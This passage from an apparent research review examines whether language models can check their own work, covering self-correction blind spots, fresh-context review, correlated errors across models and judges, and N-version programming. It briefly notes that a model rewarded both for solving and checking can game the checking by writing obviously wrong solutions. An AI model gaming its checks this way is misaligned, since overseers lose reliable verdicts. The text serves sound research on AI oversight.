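Training on checking also changed how the models worked when they weren't asked for a verdict. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue those solutions. The copy trained to check reached the right answer significantly more often than the copy trained to solve.

Adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote over several of its own answers raised accuracy on one set of problems from 55.2% to 56.4%. For the copy trained to solve, adding verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%.

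These results support the idea that one network can learn to check and then use that skill on its own work. However, a model often has to solve a problem again to judge an answer, so the training on checking may partly have been practice in solving. The checking test also used another model's solutions, so it can't show whether the trained models were worse at spotting their own errors than another model's.

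At all three sizes, alternating between the two kinds of training worked better than training on solving alone, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. *V<sub>1</sub>* (2026) likewise found that a model became better at solving when its training also included comparing pairs of its own solutions. But it warns that a model rewarded for both jobs can make the checking easy by writing solutions that are obviously wrong.

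### Dialogue within one model

DeepSeek-R1 differs because the dialogue in its reasoning arose without training on separate roles. To detect this dialogue, Kim and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro count four kinds of passage in each reasoning text: questions that the text goes on to answer, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them. A phrase such as "Wait, that can't be right" counted as a conflict. A human rater's counts agreed reasonably well with Gemini's, best for conflicts and least well for questions.

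Gemini also estimated how many distinct voices each text contained. In a test on 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names, its estimates correlated strongly with the real number of speakers (0.86), so it can count voices when a text really does have several speakers.

The researchers then intervened inside a smaller model distilled from R1, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature activated on expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!". They tested the model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

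On 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also added almost six explicit checks per solution on average. Other features linked to conversation helped much less, improving accuracy by about 4 points more than features with no such link.

The intervention shows that the conversational style, or something closely tied to it, helps the model find answers. It is weaker evidence about checking. In the researchers' statistical analysis, only about a fifth of the gain came through checking and related habits such as setting subgoals. Also, checking a Countdown solution mostly means comparing its result with a number given in the question, and even a checker with exactly the same blind spots as the solver can notice when the two numbers differ.

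Training on dialogue also helped. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models with 3 billion weights on correct solutions to the same problems, written as either conversations or monologues, and then rewarded them for right answers. After 40 steps of this second stage, the conversation-trained Qwen model solved 38% of the puzzles and the monologue-trained one solved 28%. For Llama, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. A Qwen model without this fine-tuning eventually caught up. In the earlier *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained larger Qwen models to reason as several characters and found that this helped when one prompt contained several problems.

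Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied error detection more directly in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted a wrong sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four small open models on grade-school problems. The three models distilled from R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though their written reasoning had carried the mistake through to a wrong result.

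The researchers then compared the models' internal activity during these recoveries with their activity in normal runs and found a pattern they could strengthen or weaken. In the fourth model, Qwen3-4B, strengthening it raised accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and weakening it cut accuracy to just over 50%. This suggests that a network can contain a checking process developers can adjust, and that some of the checking never appears in the text.

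### Most second looks change nothing

The main objection to this view is that reasoning models seem to check themselves constantly but rarely correct anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight open models do after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each model, used another model to mark every point where a possible answer appeared, and compared each answer with the next.

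Over 90% of these rechecks confirmed the existing answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes self-checking look worse than it is, because many of the first answers were right and needed no correction. Another of their experiments gives a better estimate. In it, a small detector stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it appeared to reach a first answer. Average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when the model could finish. The later reasoning therefore cut errors from 19.1% to 15.3%, or by about a fifth, and by more than half on the easiest set of problems. These reductions are probably overestimates, since the detector may have stopped some solutions before they reached a real answer.

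These figures also measure correction, which is harder than detection. A model may detect an error and still fail to find the right answer. For oversight, a warning would be useful even without a correction.

Other studies found even less benefit. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking after its first answer, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

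Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first full solution in a model's reasoning with the alternatives that followed. Excluding cases where both were right, the later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in 0.9% to 7.1% of cases and turned a right one wrong in 13.0% to 21.2%. This seems to conflict with the small net gains that Kang and colleagues measured, but that earlier study counted every repeated answer, including quick confirmations, while Jiang and colleagues looked at alternative solutions.

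### Has checking moved into the first answer?

Kang and colleagues count only corrections made after a model's first answer. If the model corrects a mistake in the third line of its reasoning and then answers correctly, their method records a correct first answer and no correction. So the model may still be checking its reasoning before that answer, but this method can't detect it.

Some of their own results fit this explanation. They took long solutions from stronger models, cut them off after one to six candidate answers, and trained two models with 7 or 8 billion weights on each version, using the same amount of text each time. In one set of these experiments, models trained on the solutions with the most candidate answers scored about 4 points higher on average than those trained on the solutions with the fewest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections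 for only 0.3. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on two other models, improving first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points but adding at most 0.3 points through later corrections.

Models also seem more likely to correct themselves early on. When Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that its reasoning contained an error, it made a real correction 67% of the time if it was still writing its first solution. In later solutions, 95% of its responses were refusals or superficial edits that kept the faulty reasoning. Because the researchers pointed out the error, the result doesn't show that the model could have found it on its own.

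Other evidence suggests that the better first answers have little to do with checking. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training examples that contained a real correction, from none to all. This made no clear difference to accuracy or to how often the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one, which stayed at about 4% to 6%. If the models had learned to check from these texts, they should have learned more from real corrections than from repeated confirmations. The researchers suspect that longer solutions help because they show several ways to solve the same problem.

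Checks on intermediate steps don't seem to correct much either. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that when models recheck an earlier result in their reasoning, they mostly confirm it. The experiment by Chen and colleagues is therefore the best evidence that checking can move into the first answer, because their models were rewarded only for verdicts and still became better at recovering from planted mistakes. The accuracy gains that Luo and colleagues report for distilled debates could have either cause.

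If checking does move into the first answer, the remaining errors will be mostly those that the model can't detect. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 200 wrong and can detect 150 of those errors when it checks. Training then teaches it to avoid 140 of the 150 while it is solving:

| | Wrong answers | Errors it can detect | Errors it can't detect | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
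| Before training | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| After training | 60 | 10 | 50 | 83% |

The trained model's ability to check is unchanged. It should still reject about 150 of the original 200 errors, and no more wrong answers get past it than before. But it now approves 50 of its 60 remaining errors, and further self-checks would catch at most 10 more. A developer who saw only the miss rate might wrongly conclude that training had ruined the checking.

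Real models seem to miss most of the errors in their own reasoning. In the experiment by Phan and colleagues, R1-based models recovered from planted wrong sums in 55% to 78% of cases. When their reasoning went wrong without interference, they reached the right final answer only about 7% to 11% of the time. Part of this gap must come from difficulty, since models tend to make their own errors on harder problems. These models would also rarely make a mistake like the planted sum 3 + 4 = 6 themselves.

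Some errors remain because the model lacks a fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions about chemical compounds. The models drafted an answer, wrote questions to test its claims, answered those questions independently and then revised the draft. On formation energies, a measured or calculated property of a compound, the error rate was 29.5%, compared with 31.3% for a single answer. The researchers count this as no improvement. The models lacked the reference value, so checking their answers could not supply it. Tools that looked up the value did reduce the errors.

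## The view that independence is lost with shared weights or shared context

A model that gets a question wrong because it lacks some knowledge needs that same knowledge to notice the mistake. Suppose a model takes "a third as many yellow eggs as pink" to mean that some of the pink eggs are yellow. It leaves the yellow eggs out of the total and answers 24. When it checks its work, it reads the phrase the same way and gets 24 again. The check makes the answer look more reliable without making it more likely to be right. A separate checker might have read the phrase differently, and merging it with the solver removes that chance.

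Other errors are only slips. A model that understands the phrase can still drop a term, because it picks each token partly at random, but it will probably include the term on a second pass. If 60 of 100 wrong answers come from slips and 40 from gaps in what the model knows, a second pass by the same model that catches 90% of the slips and none of the gaps leaves 46 errors. A third pass leaves about 41, nearly all from gaps. So the case against the merged model depends on what share of its errors come from gaps, and that share probably grows as training removes the slips.

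The solver and checker in a distilled model share both weights and a context, which are easy to confuse. Sharing weights gives them the same gaps in knowledge, while sharing a context means the checker reads the solver's reasoning as part of its own answer. If the shared context is the problem, a developer can run the same model again on the finished work alone. That won't help if the problem is the shared weights, in which case the developer needs a different model or outside evidence.

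### Checking your own family

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest test of shared weights in November 2025. They had 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge answers to them. The benchmarks ranged from Sudoku and contest maths to general knowledge. They compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The models judged answers in a separate run, so the context in which a model had solved the problem can't explain the differences.

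Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers from their own family, and most from checking answers from other families. Better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Training the Qwen models for reasoning made them much better at solving problems and less likely to reject right answers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

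Similarity between models seems to matter even across families. Lu and colleagues converted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close each solver's solutions were to each checker's. In 108 pairs from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. Some of these families were related, since the study counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although the same company made both.

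These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of shared weights from how hard the errors are to spot. When a strong model checks its own work, the mistakes are few and hard to spot, while some of the other families' mistakes come from weak solvers. This difference explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because Jin and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in their study of medical images and still found that small models were more likely to accept their own errors.

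How much self-checking helps also depends on the task. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires applying the rules, while checking an answer about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Self-checking helped more on logic and maths than on factual questions, which fits the argument about knowledge gaps. But it helped little on any of the tasks, so missing knowledge can't be the only reason it fails.

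Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that strong reasoning models may already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". Qwen3 models used them in 96% of outputs and DeepSeek-R1 models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A further check would then catch few additional errors, just as when checking moves into the first answer.

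A phrase like "wait" doesn't prove that a model really checked its answer, though, since most of the rechecks that Kang and colleagues examined only confirmed the existing answer. A better test would have a strong solver and equally strong models from other families judge the solver's wrong answers. If the other models missed about as many errors as the solver did, the remaining errors would simply be hard to catch. If they caught many more, the solver would have errors that its own checks can't catch, however early it makes those checks.

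### The same error under two labels

Shared context can impair checking even when the model has the knowledge it needs. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. Only the label showing who wrote the error differed, so a model that fixes the error in the user's message but not in its own answer can't be failing for lack of knowledge.

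The test has three sets of problems. One has trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Another has grade-school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes, and the third has harder maths problems with mistakes that language models really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error labelled as the model's own) / (accuracy after the same error labelled as the user's),

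where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer. A blind spot of zero means the label makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from errors labelled as its own.

In 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Most closed models don't let users write the start of the model's answer, so Tsui could test only two older Claude models:

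| Model | Problems | Accuracy, user's error | Accuracy, own error | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grade-school maths | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder maths | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Grade-school maths | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
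| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

On average, Haiku recovered from 52.5% of the trivial errors that appeared in its own answers. Sonnet recovered from only 41.4%, even though it can compute 1 + 1.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot in the open models shrank by 89.3% on average, which would leave it at about 7%. "But" and "However" helped less. Every item in the test contains an error, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

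Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 such words respectively. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them about maths. Its blind spot on the maths problems and trivial questions fell by 76%, which suggests the model had learned a general habit of correcting itself.

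Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some were slightly better at fixing their own errors than the user's. The Qwen3 models make a useful comparison because the same weights can run with or without reasoning. Without it, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of its own errors. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89.4%. The weights therefore contained the knowledge needed to correct most of these errors.

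Tsui also looked for the label's effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The average difference in internal activity between the two conditions gave a direction that seems to represent whose text the model is reading. Shifting the activity towards "user" along this direction made the models correct more of their own errors, even on problems that Tsui hadn't used to find the direction. "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism.

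This is fairly good news for distillation. A distilled checker has to find errors in text it has just written, which is where ordinary models do worst. But debate transcripts contain many mistakes followed by corrections, and Luo and colleagues prioritized these cases when distilling debates. Training on them could plausibly reduce the blind spot in the same way as Tsui's 5,306 examples.

Most of the planted errors are easy for a model to fix once it looks for them, which limits what the result shows. Tsui also collected mistakes that small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models but attributed them to the user. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases. They may have noticed some of the other errors without fixing them, since the test counts only right final answers. Most of the remaining failures probably come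 from missing knowledge or the difficulty of the problem, which changing the label can't fix.

### A spectral explanation with serious problems

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat the model's internal state as something that changes with each token, and write *h<sub>t</sub>* for the state after token *t*. A small disturbance in one state changes the next by an amount that depends on a matrix, *J<sub>t</sub>*. Over *T* tokens, these effects multiply:

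*F* = *J*<sub>1</sub> × *J*<sub>2</sub> × … × *J<sub>T</sub>*.

The spectral radius of *F*, written *ρ*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It indicates whether a disturbance grows or dies away when *F* acts on it repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when *ρ* is at least 1. In their account, a mistake disturbs the state, the disturbance persists, and the model's later text then fits the mistake.

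The proof assumes that the matrices are bounded, that *F* has a single largest eigenvalue, and that each token's state is the previous token's state plus an update. The last assumption doesn't fit transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. In a transformer, updates add up from layer to layer within each token, and tokens influence one another through attention.

The argument also doesn't explain why the label matters. An error in the user's message disturbs the model's state too, but the proof treats the error as an outside input to which *F* doesn't apply. A disturbance that grows might well be easier to notice than one that fades.

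The explanation of "Wait" has other problems. Petrova and Vejsiu state that a word triggers correction if its effect on the state exceeds (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*), but their proof derives the opposite inequality. When *ρ* is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should trigger correction. They acknowledge that the threshold is meaningless in that range, but it is the only range where they expect a blind spot. To explain why "Wait" succeeds, they use a *ρ* of 0.95, where, by their own theorem, there is no blind spot to remove.

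In their experiments, conventionally trained models had a *ρ* above 1 and blind spots of 61–70%, while models trained by reinforcement learning had a *ρ* below 1 and blind spots of 8–14%. But the difference in training could explain this gap without the theory. Tsui's explanation has better support because the blind spot shrank when Tsui changed the training data.

### What a fresh context recovers

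If the label and the surrounding conversation cause some of the missed errors, a new session should help. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions:

| Review | What the reviewer sees | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
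| Fresh session | The finished piece only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original request | The request and the finished piece | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds with the share of its complaints that match a planted error. In the first version of Song's study, the fresh session scored 4.0 F1 points higher than a single review in the same session. Song (2026) repeats that figure in *Cross-Context Verification*, but it no longer holds. Song later excluded one run because its records could not be confirmed as unedited model output, and the gap fell to 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26).

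The fresh session still beat a second review in the same session by 6.9 points. Language could also explain this gap, because the model reviewed the Korean artefacts in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh one. The model missed more than 70% of the planted errors in both the fresh session and the single same-session review.

A fresh session also loses its value if the second reviewer reads the first reviewer's conclusions before forming its own. In a small pilot, Song had one instance of Claude Opus 4.6 review three pieces, then gave its 15 findings to a second instance, with a separate context, to confirm or reject. The second instance confirmed all 15, and a third instance, which made the final decision, accepted them all. Judging by the F1 score, only about a third of the findings matched a planted error.

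A new context can also help because it is shorter. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a long task in which the chance of error rises as the context fills up. Splitting the task among fresh instances avoids that rise, but each handoff loses some information, so splitting helps only when the task is long enough. They measured both effects for one model on a bookkeeping task and predicted that splitting would start to do better at about 10 steps. It did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested. The experiment tested doing work rather than reviewing it, but a reviewer in a long session probably faces the same problem. Song estimates that a working session often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while a fresh review needs only about 5,000.

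Anchan and Sen treat shared errors separately. They assume that a checker that would normally catch a share *q* of errors catches *q*(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is its dependence on the solver (not the spectral radius). A checker that would normally catch 80% of errors would catch only 40% if its dependence were 0.5. A fresh context can raise *q* by removing clutter, and it may lower *ρ* by removing the solver's reasoning, but the part of *ρ* that comes from the weights remains.

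They also describe results in information theory that favour a single model. If several agents have no information that one agent lacks, an ideal single agent can do at least as well, because passing messages can lose information but can't add any. This supports merging roles, but it assumes the single agent uses everything in its context perfectly. In Tsui's experiments, models often failed to use knowledge they had.

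### When separate calls are not enough

Work on mathematical proofs suggests that clearing the context solves only part of the problem. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that tries to prove results no one has proved before. When one session both wrote and checked a proof, it tended to accept its own argument, much as DeepSeek's generator did when it assessed its proofs in one go. The researchers' earliest attempts avoided this by using separate calls to the same model, so that the checker didn't see the solver's reasoning, but the checker still often missed subtle flaws. The paper gives no figures for this stage, so it is unclear how much the separate calls helped.

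The later version of QED did far better, still using the same model to prove and to check. It divides the checking into narrow tasks. One stage compares the proved statement with the original problem word by word, in case the prover has made the problem easier. It also looks up every cited theorem in its source. Another stage goes through the proof line by line, but only if the proof passes these checks. The prover has to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, so that it can't skip an argument by writing "clearly".

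With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, this version accepted 17 of 214 proofs from 18 research projects, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. An and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17, but it is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, not the miss rate. With only 17 cases, that share could still be as high as about 16%. They report no expert verdicts on the 197 rejected proofs, so the checker may have rejected some correct ones.

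Still, 17 correct proofs on open problems are strong evidence that a model can catch its own errors. QED also lets different models check one another, but this result didn't depend on that. The checking probably worked because of the narrower tasks and the use of outside sources, although the researchers did not run the old and new checkers on the same proofs.

### Four reasons the same model can still check

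Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, give a fuller account of how a model can usefully check its own work. They list four advantages that a checker can have over a solver with the same weights:

- **Alternatives.** Several attempts at the same task expose disagreements that no single attempt would reveal.
- **Focus.** The checker can devote a whole run to a few claims, while the solver had to produce everything.
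- **Evidence.** It can open a source file or repeat a calculation that the solver never thought to question.
- **Experience.** Written instructions from past failures can tell it where to look.

One of their examples involves three attempts to report a company's annual revenue. Two attempts use a draft report and give 100 million, and the third uses the final report and gives 120 million. All three label the figure as dollars. One checker investigates the disagreement and finds that the final report replaced the draft. A second checker tests what all three have in common, looks up the currency in the source and finds that it should be euros. A third run of the model combines the findings and corrects the report. Voting would have chosen 100 million dollars, which has the wrong amount and the wrong currency.

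Zhang and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks of long office and coding tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each checked their own attempts without seeing the answers or the grading criteria. The average scores were:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Model reads all ten attempts and picks one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
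| Model can also use files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks one and revises it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Having the model read its ten attempts and pick the best one helped very little. Access to files and tools helped more, and the full procedure improved scores over a single attempt by 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude. So a model can usefully check work produced by the same weights, but most of the benefit came from giving the checker evidence and telling it what to look for.

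In the same experiment, all ten of Claude's attempts on one of the benchmarks agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of those claims were wrong. Each attempt had its own context, so these shared errors must come from the weights or from something misleading in the task. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

Choosing among the attempts worked well only when they disagreed. In those cases, the choice scored 6.1 points above the average attempt, compared with 0.6 points when all the attempts gave the same answer. The checker that challenged shared claims never rejected a correct one, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of those misses, it confirmed that an intermediate result was correct and stopped before reaching the later step that contained the error.

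More experience can help with this. Zhang and colleagues had Claude read its failures and the graders' comments, then write new checking instructions. On two benchmarks, adding these to instructions written by people raised scores on unseen tasks by 6.8 and 3.7 points. Some were warnings not to treat a repeated calculation as confirmation just because it matched the other attempts. The graders' comments came from outside the model, so Claude did not discover this weakness from its own verdicts alone.

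Distillation into a single run would preserve only some of these advantages. The model could learn the instructions in training and keep its access to files, but it would no longer have ten attempts to compare and would have less room to focus on a few claims. Even with all the attempts still available, merging the two VeriHarness checkers into one context lowered performance by 0.8 points.

### Can repeated self-critique run out of information?

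A checker that keeps missing the same errors gains little from trying again. Brilliant (2026) states this intuition as a theorem in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*. In the theorem, *G* is the answer, *T* is whether it is right, *S* is the checker's verdict, and *Z* describes the kinds of problem on which solver and checker both tend to fail. The theorem is about mutual information, *I*, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

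The crucial assumption is that once *G* and *Z* are known, the verdict reveals nothing more about whether the answer is right. In other words, the checker can react to the kind of problem but can't tell a right answer from a wrong one within that kind. The proof then takes two steps. The verdict and *Z* together reveal

*I*(*T*; *S*, *Z* | *G*) = *I*(*T*; *Z* | *G*) + *I*(*T*; *S* | *G*, *Z*)

about correctness, and the assumption makes the last term zero. But the verdict and *Z* together must reveal at least as much as the verdict alone, so

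*I*(*T*; *S* | *G*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *Z* | *G*).

The same proof covers any number of verdicts, as long as the assumption holds for all of them together.

Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, and all its answers look equally plausible. Overall it is right 60% of the time, so removing all doubt about which answers are right would take 0.97 bits per answer. Knowing whether a question is easy or hard provides only 0.30 bits. Under Brilliant's assumption, even 100 rounds of self-critique can't provide more than that. Self-critique can make the model certain that a question is easy, but one in ten of its answers to easy questions will still be wrong.

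The mathematics is sound, but the assumption is very strong. A checker normally rereads the question, and if it sometimes notices that a sum leaves out the yellow eggs, its verdict distinguishes right answers from wrong ones of the same kind, so the assumption fails. It also fails if the checker opens a source file, runs a test or looks up a theorem, as the checkers in VeriHarness and QED do. Brilliant excludes checkers with independent access to the truth for this reason.

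If researchers define *Z* after seeing the results, they can always make it detailed enough to account for everything the checker knows, which makes the limit too high to rule anything out. Brilliant acknowledges this and suggests fixing *Z* in advance, for example with an existing list of error types. Even then, the limit might be high enough to allow very good self-checking. Brilliant doesn't measure the limit for any real model, so the theorem describes when repeated self-critique would be weak but doesn't show that it is.

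The available experiments suggest that extra rounds of review often add little. In an earlier study that Song summarises, a single fresh review had an F1 score of 0.376, while versions with several rounds scored between 0.263 and 0.303. The extra rounds produced false alarms faster than they found real errors. But this was only one reviewing task, and a checker with better training or tools might score higher.

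Developers can measure how much a particular checker's approval raises the odds that an answer is right. If the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, one acceptance triples those odds, which raises a 50% chance to 75%. A second acceptance raises it to 90% if the two verdicts are independent, but leaves it at 75% if the second always repeats the first. In a single run, the second verdict comes after the first in the same text, so a developer should not count it as independent without testing it against an answer key.

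## The view that separate models were never very independent

Models from different companies learn from much the same public text, and their developers then train them towards similar kinds of answers. If two such models already fail on the same questions, putting the solver and the checker into one network can't remove much independence. On this view, a merged model does overlook many of its own errors, but a separate model would have overlooked most of them too, so developers should test verdicts from separate models in the same way as verdicts from a merged one.

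### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of separately written programs into the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg.

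Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such failures are independent. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the 241 outputs from each test with those of a reference program.

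Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 tests, based on the test statistic in the paper.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than these totals suggest. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of the same tests. Chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure. Comparing the two programs could have exposed the Virginia program's errors only where their wrong outputs differed.

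About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones. Training could similarly leave language models with common errors if it removes the errors peculiar to each model first.

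*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to some supporters of N-version programming who criticised the experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years after the original paper, with AI systems in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

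Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once, so correlation caused most of the failures that remained after voting.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports a similar pattern for 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When every program in a vote came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Separate models were therefore far from independent, but still more independent than repeated attempts by one model.

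### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions reveal more than whether two models are both wrong, because they also show whether the models chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on the published results of two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. They also estimated which properties of a pair of models predict the same wrong answer:

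| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On HELM, high accuracy predicted shared errors much better than a shared company did. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company mattered slightly more than accuracy, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models.

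Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models can choose the same one without having learned the mistake from the same text. Errors in the answer key could also make good models look alike. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the comparison counts a shared mistake. This would affect accurate models most, since they make few real mistakes.

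Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Goel and colleagues define similarity as

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Their version also uses the probability that a model gives each option, but single answers are enough to show how it works. If two models are each right on 80% of questions with ten options, they should both be right on 64% and share a wrong answer on about 0.4%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.3.

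More accurate models were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so the later stages of training may contribute to it.

This similarity also affected how models judged one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Even after they adjusted for accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

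Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula for averaging, *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

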